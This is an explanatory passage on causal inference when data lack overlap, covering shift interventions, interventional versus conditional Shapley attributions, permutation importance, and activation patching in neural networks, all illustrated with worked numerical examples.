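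Wording that shows only the tone should not affect the two predictions, because each prediction already takes the tone as given. The rest of the text affects the predictions only as far as it matters for the outcome. The predictions therefore reduce each text to a pair of numbers, which can be the same for a polite text and a rude one.

To test the method, Gui and Veitch combined 10,685 real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. Across eight settings, their 95% confidence intervals contained that effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, compared with at most 2% for intervals based on the outcome predictions alone. In real complaints about financial companies, polite complaints were about 4 percentage points less likely than others to receive a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was an increase of 20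 points.

The method can't restore overlap that is truly absent. If everyone wrote politely about minor problems and rudely about serious ones, the tone would still be predictable from the seriousness of the problem. Gui and Veitch note that the estimated probabilities would show this failure, provided the predictions are accurate. Accuracy is hard to achieve, because the model has to learn from texts that were rude how a different, polite text would have fared if it were rude.

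### Reporting a range

A researcher who lacks data for part of the population can report bounds on the answer. Suppose a hospital never gives a certain drug to patients over 80, who make up 10% of its patients, and we know that 70% of the others would recover on the drug. If every patient took it, between 63% (if nobody over 80 recovered) and 73% (if everyone over 80 did) would recover. These bounds require no assumptions about how the drug affects patients over 80.

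We can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how quickly the outcome changes. Koo and colleagues compare each case the data don't cover with a nearby one they do, and assume that the expected outcomes differ by at most the limit times the distance between the cases. Suppose 60% of 80-year-olds recover on the drug, and the recovery rate changes by at most 2 percentage points per year of age. The rate for 85-year-olds is then between 50% and 70%. We can't confirm from the records that the limit holds after 80, so Koo and colleagues report results for several limits.

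### Asking about a smaller change

Researchers can also change the question to one they can answer with the data. They might exclude people whose characteristics never occur with one of the values being compared, hold fewer variables fixed or study a different intervention. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes all such remedies as trading some closeness to the original question for an answer that can be estimated from the data.

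One such remedy is a *shift intervention*, which moves each person a little from the value they would naturally have. Haneuse and Rotnitzky (2013), in *Estimation of the effect of interventions that modify the received treatment*, call a rule for doing this a *modified treatment policy*. They studied how the length of lung cancer surgery affects the risk of complications. A standard analysis might estimate the risk if every operation took 100 minutes, but if operations on similar patients take between 50 and 120 minutes, it is hard to imagine a reform that would make them all take the same time.

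Researchers ask what would happen if each operation were 5 minutes shorter. Applied to everyone, this rule would turn a 52-minute operation into a 47-minute one, which is outside the observed range (off-support). They therefore leave operations of 55 minutes or less unchanged. Operations of 52, 60, 90 and 120 minutes become 52, 55, 85 and 115, all within the observed range. To predict the result for a 90-minute operation, they look at similar patients whose operations took 85 minutes.

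For a policy that changes treatment *a* to *q*(*a*, *z*) for a person with Z = *z*, the overlap condition is:

if (*a*, *z*) occurs, then (*q*(*a*, *z*), *z*) also occurs.

This is much weaker than requiring every length of operation to occur for every kind of patient, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is feasible. A policy that cuts 110-minute operations to 60 minutes stays within the observed range, but perhaps no surgeon could operate that quickly on those patients. Haneuse and Rotnitzky therefore also assume that patients with the longer and shorter times are comparable.

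The answer to the new question describes the effect of slightly shorter operations on the present mix of patients, so it could be different in a hospital where operations usually take longer. We can't use it to predict what would happen if a 120-minute operation took 60 minutes. No trial could directly test a policy of finishing 5 minutes early either, because the surgeon would need to know how long the operation would otherwise have taken. But a promising result could justify a trial of something practical, such as training surgeons to stitch faster.

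Diaz Munoz and van der Laan (2011), in *Population Intervention Causal Effects Based on Stochastic Interventions*, proposed interventions that assign treatments at random. One version would draw the length of each operation from the usual distribution, shifted down by 5 minutes. Haneuse and Rotnitzky show that the same formula gives the average result whether lengths are drawn this way or each operation is shortened by 5 minutes. They object to the random version because it could assign nearly two hours to a patient whose operation took 50 minutes.

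For treatments that people either receive or don't, Kennedy multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. A probability of π becomes

δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance becomes 60%, a 25% chance becomes 33%, and a 1% chance becomes 1.5%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, so this intervention needs no overlap condition. But it provides no information about treating people who never receive the treatment. Kennedy calls such effects "more descriptive than prescriptive", since they show how outcomes vary as treatment becomes more common but seldom help a doctor decide whom to treat.

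*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes a switch to this kind of question. The researchers first planned to ask how well-being in New Zealand would change if everyone attended religious services. Fewer than 3% of non-attenders start attending in any year, too few to answer that question, so the researchers instead asked what would happen if people became more likely to start.

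When variables are coupled, even a small change to one of them can produce combinations that the data don't cover. Koo and colleagues studied hypertension among 259 mothers in California who had been exposed to seven classes of pesticide, five of which were strongly correlated. When they reduced all seven by the same percentage, up to 20%, the data still covered at least 97% of the combinations. When they reduced only one class, the neonicotinoids, a quarter of the combinations fell outside the data at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%.

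A standard method suggested that reducing neonicotinoids alone by any amount would lower the risk of hypertension. Koo and colleagues then allowed the risk outside the region to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance. For reductions of 5% or more, their intervals then included an effect of zero. Allowing for this change barely changed the results for reducing all seven classes together, just as we can learn *a* + *b* from the hospital's records even when we can't learn *a* or *b*.

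## Should correlated inputs be varied separately when explaining a model?

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. A trained model produces an output even for combinations of inputs that never occur, and many attribution methods run the model on such combinations. Researchers disagree about whether attribution methods should do this.

Suppose a greenhouse has a north and a south thermometer, and a program uses their readings, x₁ and x₂, to set how much water the plants get. A reading of 0 is the average temperature, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. One day both thermometers read 1 and the program's output is 1, compared with an average output of 0. How much did each reading contribute?

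### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. They join one at a time, we note how much each adds to the total on joining, and we average these amounts over every possible order. If v(S) is what a group S would earn on its own and there are n participants, the *Shapley value* of participant i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

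where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the group. The factor with factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For two participants, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of Shapley's conditions. The shares must add up to the total, participants who add equal amounts to every group must get equal shares, and a participant who never adds anything must get nothing. If two ventures merge, each participant's share must be the sum of their shares in the two.

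To explain a model, we treat its inputs as the participants and define v(S) as the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. We can't run the model without a value for every input, so we have to fill in the unknown ones. Let K be the known inputs, k their values in the case we are explaining, and R the unknown inputs.

- The *conditional* value function fills in values that occur together with the known ones: v(S) = E[f(k, R) | K = k].
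- The *interventional* value function fills in values from the overall distribution of R, whatever the known inputs are: v(S) = E[f(k, R)].

Suppose we know only that the north thermometer reads 1. The conditional method averages the program's output over the south readings from days when the north thermometer read 1. The interventional method enters 1 for the north thermometer and averages over the south readings from all days. The two methods agree if the readings are independent.

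Suppose the program returns the north reading, so f = x₁, and the readings follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. When one thermometer reads 1, the other reads 0.9 on average.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither reading known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected output, only north known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only south known | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
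| **Attribution to north** | **1** | **0.55** |
| **Attribution to south** | **0** | **0.45** |

The conditional attribution to the north thermometer is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.55. The program doesn't use the south thermometer's reading, but the conditional method gives it almost half the credit because it predicts the output well.

### Two programs that agree on all real data

If the two thermometers instead always show the same reading, f = x₁ gives the same output every day as a second program, g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), because x₁ − x₂ is always zero.

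The interventional method attributes 1 to the north thermometer and 0 to the south one for f. For g, it attributes 11 and −10, because g equals 11x₁ − 10x₂. The conditional method attributes 0.5 to each thermometer for both programs, because either reading alone is enough to predict the output.

Both interventional answers are correct here, because f and g are different programs. In the hospital example, the records also fitted many pairs of drug effects, but only one pair could be true.

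Whether the difference matters depends on why the readings agree. If the south thermometer breaks and shows 0 while the north one shows 1, f still returns 1 but g returns 11, and the plants drown. Only the interventional attributions reveal this danger. But if the program creates x₂ by copying x₁, the two can never differ, so the figures 11 and −10 describe behaviour that can't affect the plants.

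### The case for varying inputs separately

Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should measure the effect of setting an input. When the inputs in S are set, the remaining inputs keep their usual relations with each other but not with those in S, so the expected output equals the interventional v(S).

They object that the conditional method can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, as it does with the south thermometer. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a participant who adds nothing gets nothing, because that condition applies to v, and under the conditional method the south reading adds something to v by helping us predict the output.

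SHAP is a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined these values with the conditional method. Conditional values are hard to compute, so they assumed that the inputs were independent and calculated interventional values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional values are the right quantity, and they warn other researchers against modifying SHAP to approximate the conditional values more closely.

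They also tested both methods on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements. They took the correct attribution to be an input's coefficient times its distance from its average, and the interventional values came closer to this than the conditional ones. However, for a linear model the interventional value equals that product by definition. The test shows that conditioning gives a different answer, but not that this answer is wrong for someone who wants to know something else about the model.

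*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) offers another argument against conditioning. If the north reading caused the south one, the north thermometer should get a credit of 1, for everything we learn from its reading, and the south thermometer should get 0. If the south reading caused the north one, the south thermometer should get 0.9 and the north one 0.1. Averaging the two cases gives 0.55 for the north thermometer and 0.45 for the south, which are exactly the conditional attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. In the greenhouse, neither reading affects the other, because both depend on the weather.

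That is a good reason not to interpret conditional attributions as causal effects. But we can also interpret them non-causally, as a measure of how much information each input gives about the output.

### The case for keeping inputs together

The statisticians Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland defend conditioning for uses such as risk management. According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), they argue that the interventional method runs the model on inputs that never occur, which produces implausibly large attributions when inputs are highly correlated. The figures of 11 and −10 are an example. A greenhouse owner who saw them might conclude that the program waters the plants less when the south side is hot, which it has never done.

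Conditioning can also reveal indirect influence. A lender's model may exclude race but include postcodes closely correlated with it, as in redlining, the practice of refusing loans to certain neighbourhoods. Interventional attributions to race would be zero, while conditional ones could show the connection. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that some researchers therefore see credit for unused inputs as an advantage.

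*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows this effect in health records from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted whether each person would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. It did not use body mass index (BMI), so the interventional attribution to BMI was zero. When the researchers added BMI to the inputs being explained, the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the credit given to the others. This could help an auditor find a hidden stand-in for a sensitive characteristic, although a simple correlation check could find one too.

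Conditional values are hard to compute because we need to know how the unknown inputs vary for every set of known ones. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million such sets. Aas and colleagues approximate these distributions by fitting a normal distribution or a more flexible variant, or by giving more weight to recorded cases that resemble the one being explained. An error in the approximation changes the explanation even if the model stays the same.

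### Letting the purpose decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on what the user wants to learn. It describes interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and illustrates the difference with two experiments.

In the first, researchers trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average across all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one, which often spread credit to inputs that the model barely used.

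This test favours the interventional method, because it changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. It shows which entries on the form affect the model's output. An applicant deciding what to do in real life has a harder problem, since paying off a debt may change several entries at once.

Even an interventional attribution doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower an input to improve their score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so the attribution to x is +2. That person might try to raise x further, but this would lower the score, which is already at its maximum.

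In the second experiment, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that tends to use one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it could easily use a gene that was only correlated with one of the 40. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it spread credit among correlated genes.

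The researchers also found a faster way to share credit among correlated genes. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, and computed interventional values for the new model. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours, and the two approaches worked about equally well. Both give credit to correlated genes that have no effect on the drug response, so they are more useful for choosing which genes to test than for deciding which ones matter.

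Sarpong and Commey likewise hold that the two value functions measure different things. The interventional one measures how the prediction would change if we forced an input to take another value, while the conditional one measures how our expectation of the prediction changes when we observe the input. They urge researchers to state which one they used. Many users may not know, since one popular tool for models built from decision trees offers both. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

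### Does either choice work?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22", because each has a serious flaw.

Conditional attributions depend on which inputs we decide to list. Suppose a model has inputs A and B, and we add a third input, C, that is always equal to B. The model's behaviour on real data doesn't change, but its explanation can. With two inputs, the attributions are

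- φ(A) = ½ Δ(A) + ½ Δ(A | B)
- φ(B) = ½ Δ(B) + ½ Δ(B | A),

where Δ(A) is what A adds when nothing else is known and Δ(A | B) is what it adds once B is known. With the copy included, they become

- φ(A) = ⅓ Δ(A) + ⅔ Δ(A | B)
- φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓ Δ(B) + ⅙ Δ(B | A).

In the greenhouse with a correlation of 0.9, the north thermometer adds 1 when nothing else is known but only 0.1 once we know the south reading. If we list the south reading twice, the attribution to the north thermometer falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and the two copies get 0.30 each. With nine copies it falls to 0.19, although the program still uses only the north reading. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results if only one of them lists both a sensitive characteristic and another input that always matches it.

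Interventional attributions don't change when we add unused copies of an input, but they depend on how the model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and their product, x₃. When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, x₃ must be 6, but the interventional method will also enter other values for x₃. The model wasn't trained to respond sensibly to such inputs, yet its responses affect the explanation of an ordinary case.

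Some objections to Shapley values apply even when inputs are independent. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, the Shapley values split the result equally between them, whatever their sizes. For inputs of 1 and 100, each gets 50.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* rejects the conclusion that these flaws rule out Shapley values, and suggests rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two methods agree. In the greenhouse, we could replace the two readings with their average, m, and their difference, d. The first program becomes f = m + 0.5d and the second becomes g = m + 10.5d. If the thermometers always give the same reading, d is always 0, and both methods attribute 1 to the average and 0 to the difference for both programs. The methods now agree, but we no longer learn how much each thermometer contributed.

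### Shuffling one input at a time

*Permutation importance*, a different kind of attribution that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model relies on an input across a whole dataset. It shuffles that input's values among the cases and records how much the model's error grows.

Shuffling a column also separates it from the columns it is correlated with. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If we shuffle the pregnancy column, we test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model then has to *extrapolate*, or make predictions far from its training data.

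To find out how much this matters, they simulated data in which they knew the importance of every input. Ten inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and the outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

They gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of either 0.9 or zero, and kept the other inputs independent. They then trained three kinds of model on 2,000 cases: a linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

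All three models ranked the inputs correctly when there was no correlation. Once correlation was added, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regression still ranked everything correctly, because a linear model extrapolates well when the true relation is linear. The distortion therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

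A simpler simulation showed how it arises. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was closely correlated with x₁, so the training data lay near the line x₁ = x₂. The forest's predictions followed x₁ near this line, but far from it, where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, some trees based their predictions on cases where both inputs were high and others on cases where both were low. Shuffling x₂ moved many cases into this region and changed their predictions, so x₂ seemed important. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions far from the data that varied widely between trained networks.

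The importance score for x₂ correctly reflected that the forest's predictions depended on x₂ in that region. But it was a misleading guide to the data, where x₂ had no effect on the outcome, and to how the forest worked on ordinary cases.

Hooker and Mentch tried four replacements:

- redraw the input from the values it takes when the other inputs are what they are;
- remove the input and train a new model;
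- shuffle the input and train a new model on the shuffled data;
- redraw the input as in the first method and train a new model.

All four measures gave the same ranking, apart from random variation, and none ranked x₁ and x₂ too high. Both inputs scored lower when they were correlated. For a linear model, each measure is proportional to the square of the input's coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs don't explain. At a correlation of 0.9 between two normally distributed inputs, that part is 19%, the same figure that limited our estimate of one drug's effect. At a correlation of 1 it is zero, so both inputs seem unimportant, because a model can do without either one if it has the other. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing or shuffling correlated inputs in pairs, which reveals their joint importance.

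The three methods that train a new model also change what we measure. They show how well a model could do without the input, which helps someone decide what data to collect. But an auditor who wants to know how a particular model makes its decisions needs to test that model.

Extrapolation can make an explanation wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. Someone who controls how a model responds to impossible inputs can also deliberately distort explanations that rely on those inputs.

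### Staying close to the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the two value functions. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the unknown inputs as the interventional method does, but discards any combination that falls outside a region Z around the real data:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(K = k), X in Z].

Users can choose Z as the region where data density exceeds some threshold, or as the smallest region containing, for example, 99.9% of the data.

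In one test, a model returned the input x₁, which had a correlation of 0.85 with another input, x₂. A correct interventional explanation never ranks x₂ above x₁. ManifoldShap made this error in 4% of 500 cases, and the conditional method made it in more than 30%. The researchers then changed the model's outputs only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, the interventional method ranked x₂ first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did in about 10%.

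The method is therefore somewhat less accurate about the effects of single inputs, but it depends less on impossible combinations of inputs. A larger Z brings it closer to the interventional method, while a smaller Z makes it more robust. However, discarding combinations makes the inputs depend on each other again, so an input the model doesn't use can get some credit.

ManifoldShap isn't defined for the two greenhouse programs if the readings are always equal, because the real data then lie on a line and a randomly drawn pair of readings has zero probability of landing on it. If we widen the line to a very narrow band, both programs get attributions of about 0.5 for each reading, as with conditioning. ManifoldShap works best when inputs are correlated but still vary somewhat independently. If they never vary independently, we still have to choose which question to ask.

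Another approach is to keep the cheap method and check when it goes wrong. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose such a check for permutation importance in random forests. Each tree bases its prediction on a small group of training cases, and if the forest is extrapolating, these cases will be unlike the one it has to predict. The test has three steps:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data before training. This column is independent of everything else.
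2. Shuffle each column in turn and measure the average distance between the shuffled cases and the training cases behind their predictions.
3. Test whether that distance is larger than the one that results from shuffling the random column.

In a simulation with two correlated inputs out of eight, the test clearly flagged both and did not flag the six independent ones. It also flagged two uncorrelated inputs whose joint values lay on a circle, so each nearly determined the other. In another simulation, six of the eight inputs were correlated. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent inputs last, while a version that redraws each input conditional on the others ranked them first.

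The test becomes unreliable with many inputs, because the distances between cases are then too similar to compare. In simulations with up to 250 inputs and 150 cases or fewer, it increasingly missed correlated inputs. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining inputs into a few groups beforehand. The test also detects only when shuffling has produced cases far from the forest's training data. It doesn't supply a better score, so users must then decide what to measure instead.

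### Using knowledge of causes

So far, the conditional method has seemed the natural choice for learning about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that it can mislead there too. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise.

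Conditional Shapley values make a carbohydrate-rich breakfast appear to reduce the chance of diabetes, even though the two are independent. Suppose a patient's glucose level is 133. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, we would expect 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the patient probably has diabetes. After 120 units, we would expect 133 without diabetes, so the breakfast explains the reading. Once we know the glucose level, a bigger breakfast is evidence against diabetes, although it does nothing to prevent the disease.

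Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the input of interest but set the others by intervention. For an input X and a set S of other inputs, they replace the usual difference with

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where Y is the outcome, and average over the sets S with Shapley's weights. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, it no longer reveals anything about diabetes or breakfast, so the size of the breakfast gets no credit. The glucose level still gets credit, and knowing what the patient ate makes it more informative. Intervening on every input, including X, would not work here. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example, so both would get zero.

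These values describe diabetes rather than any particular program. A program that predicts diabetes from both inputs should lower its estimate after a large breakfast, and an interventional attribution would show that it does. A developer who concluded from a cc-Shapley value of zero that the program ignores breakfast would be wrong.

The method also requires a diagram of which variables cause which, with no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe had such a diagram for a well-studied set of eight proteins. When they predicted the level of one protein from the others, the conditional method gave a mixed or even negative role to the protein PKC, which has a slight positive association with the target. Their own method kept the association positive. Without a diagram, a user must first work out the causal relations, which often takes expert knowledge. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical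 as the number of inputs grows.

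## Does patching part of a network show how it normally works?

Activation patching changes the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, whereas feature attribution changes the input itself. Researchers use patching to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but a patch can put the network in a state that no input would produce.

### Replacing a component's activity

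Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence.
2. Save the activity of one component, such as a layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replace that component's activity with the saved activity.

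If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

Researchers can also copy activity in the other direction. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post in a series on choosing between explanations of a network, copying the Eiffel Tower activity into the Colosseum run tests whether the component is sufficient for the answer "Paris". Copying the Colosseum activity into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether it is necessary.

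A component may carry much more than the fact a researcher is studying. The saved activity may also represent that the landmark is a tower and made of iron, and the patch changes all of these together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, lists this among the main risks of patching, along with creating internal states that don't occur in normal operation.

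### Distributed alignment search

To isolate one concept, researchers patch only part of a component's activity. We can treat the activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A concept may correspond to a direction in this space that involves many of the numbers at once. If **v** is a direction of length 1, **a** is the activity in the run that supplies the patch and **b** is the activity in the run that receives it, the patched activity is

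**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**) **v**.

This moves the point along **v** to the position it has in the other run, and leaves its position in every perpendicular direction unchanged.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such directions by training. Researchers begin with a simple algorithm that the network might implement. For example, a network might see four objects and have to say whether the left pair and the right pair are alike in one respect: both pairs match, or neither does. An algorithm for this task could first work out whether the left pair matches and store the result in a variable L. DAS looks for L inside the network:

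1. Choose a target input and a source input. Suppose both pairs match in the target, so the correct answer is "yes", but the left pair doesn't match in the source.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the target if L took its value from the source and everything else stayed the same. Here, the answer is "no".
3. Convert the network's two states into new coordinates. Replace the target's coordinates for L with the source's, and convert the result back.
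4. Adjust the conversion, over many pairs of inputs, until the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The network's own weights don't change.

If a matrix W converts the states, the interchange in step 3 is

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_target + D W h_source],

where D keeps only the coordinates assigned to L, and I − D keeps the rest. Suppose a state has two numbers and W turns them into their sum and their difference. The target (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the source (5, 1) becomes (6, 4). If we assign the sum to L, the patched coordinates are (6, 2), which convert back to the state (4, 2).

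Researchers then test W on new pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of these trials in which the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually treat a high IIA as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Patched states that no input produces

A network computes all the numbers in a layer from the same input, so they are often strongly coupled. A patch that replaces some of them and keeps the others can easily create a combination that the network's usual inputs never produce.

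Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose the states that a network reaches for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source state at c + (r, 0) and a target state at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. If we copy only the first coordinate from the source, the patched state is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2,

which is about 41% more than the radius, so the state lies outside the disc.

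They also prove that, in general, swapping coordinates always gives a natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' individual values occurs naturally. This is the overlap condition in geometric form. A rectangle with sides parallel to the axes meets it, but a disc does not. With a disc, an experiment may happen to avoid the pairs whose swaps give unnatural states, but anyone who tries enough pairs will eventually find one.

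Grant and colleagues examined whether this happens in practice with three methods, using language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To move a state from one class to another, *mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the two classes' average states. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a state with a few active features and then rebuilds the state from them. The third method was a version of DAS.

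Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. They stress that this result alone doesn't make the methods invalid, because a state can be unnatural in ways that don't affect the network's behaviour.

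### A small network that gives the right answer in the wrong way

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an unnatural state can mislead. It takes a state of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds them to three units. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its total is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

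The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Only four states occur naturally, two in class A and two in class B.

| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
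| B2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the average of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each B state. Both patched states get a positive score, so the patch seems to work perfectly.

For B2, the patch activates unit 1, which also detects A1. For B1, it activates unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a *hidden pathway*. A researcher who looked only at the scores would think the patch made the network recognise B1 as an A in the way it normally recognises one.

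One possible check is to move a patched state to the nearest point between A1 and A2 and see whether the effect survives. For patched B1, that point is the average of A1 and A2, which scores zero, so the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But patched B2 moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it had used a unit that A1 uses. A point between two natural states also isn't necessarily natural, since the average of A1 and A2 isn't classified as A and is the only point on the line between them that scores zero.

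### When does an unnatural state matter?

Some changes to a state have no effect on what follows. In the small network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any state leaves all three units unchanged, because the changes cancel out in each sum. Such changes make up the *null space* of the weights. Adding this one to B1 gives (2, 0, 6, −3), which is nearly seven times as far from the closest natural state as patched B1 is. Yet only the patch, which is the smaller change, activates the hidden pathway.

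Changes outside the null space can be harmless too. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one number, and that this number is always large when a second number is large. A patch could make the first number small but still positive while the second stays large. That combination never occurs without patching, but the output would stay the same.

A patched state's distance from natural states is therefore a poor guide to whether the patch misleads us about how the network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying patches that gave the right answer through an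 added pathway, because those patches tended to produce states closer to natural ones than other successful patches did.

A control experiment can rule out some explanations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched a language model's activity at one position in the text and, for comparison, at the next position. Both patches moved the states a similar distance from their originals, within the range of natural variation, but they had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption of the network would not explain that difference, though a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

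A patch can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues illustrate such a *dormant change* by extending their small network with a context number k and a third class, C. The scores become:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + k − 1

The answer is the option with the highest score, or A if A and B tie for highest. When k is 0, patched B1 scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C, so the answer is A, as intended. When k is 1, C scores 0.5, so the answer becomes C. No natural state gives that answer unless k is above 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only with k at 0 would miss the problem, and nobody can test every context in a large network.

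Whether a change is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim. The small network supports the claim that a patch can make it answer "A", at least when k is 0, but patched B1 is misleading evidence that the network normally recognises class A in this way. Even a change in the null space can undermine a claim about individual weights, because it changes the individual products in a sum without changing the sum. Someone who wants to check that a direction has no effect has to change it.

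Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their patches move states outside the null space and to test the patches in varied contexts. They also propose a training penalty that keeps patched states closer to natural ones, but it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

### Two parts that normally cancel out

Hidden pathways can also arise from parts of a network that are active all the time. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network's decision depends on the sign of

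y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

where h₁ and h₂ are equal for every input. They always cancel out, so in normal operation only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Suppose the target state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source state is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. If we copy only h₂ from the source, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1. The decision flips as it would if h₂ carried the relevant information.

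If we copy h₁ and h₂ together, y stays at 1. Both results are correct. Copying h₂ alone shows what happens when h₂ changes and h₁ stays fixed, which never happens naturally, while copying both shows what the pair contributes when its members change together. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, but a similar possibility is central to a dispute about DAS.

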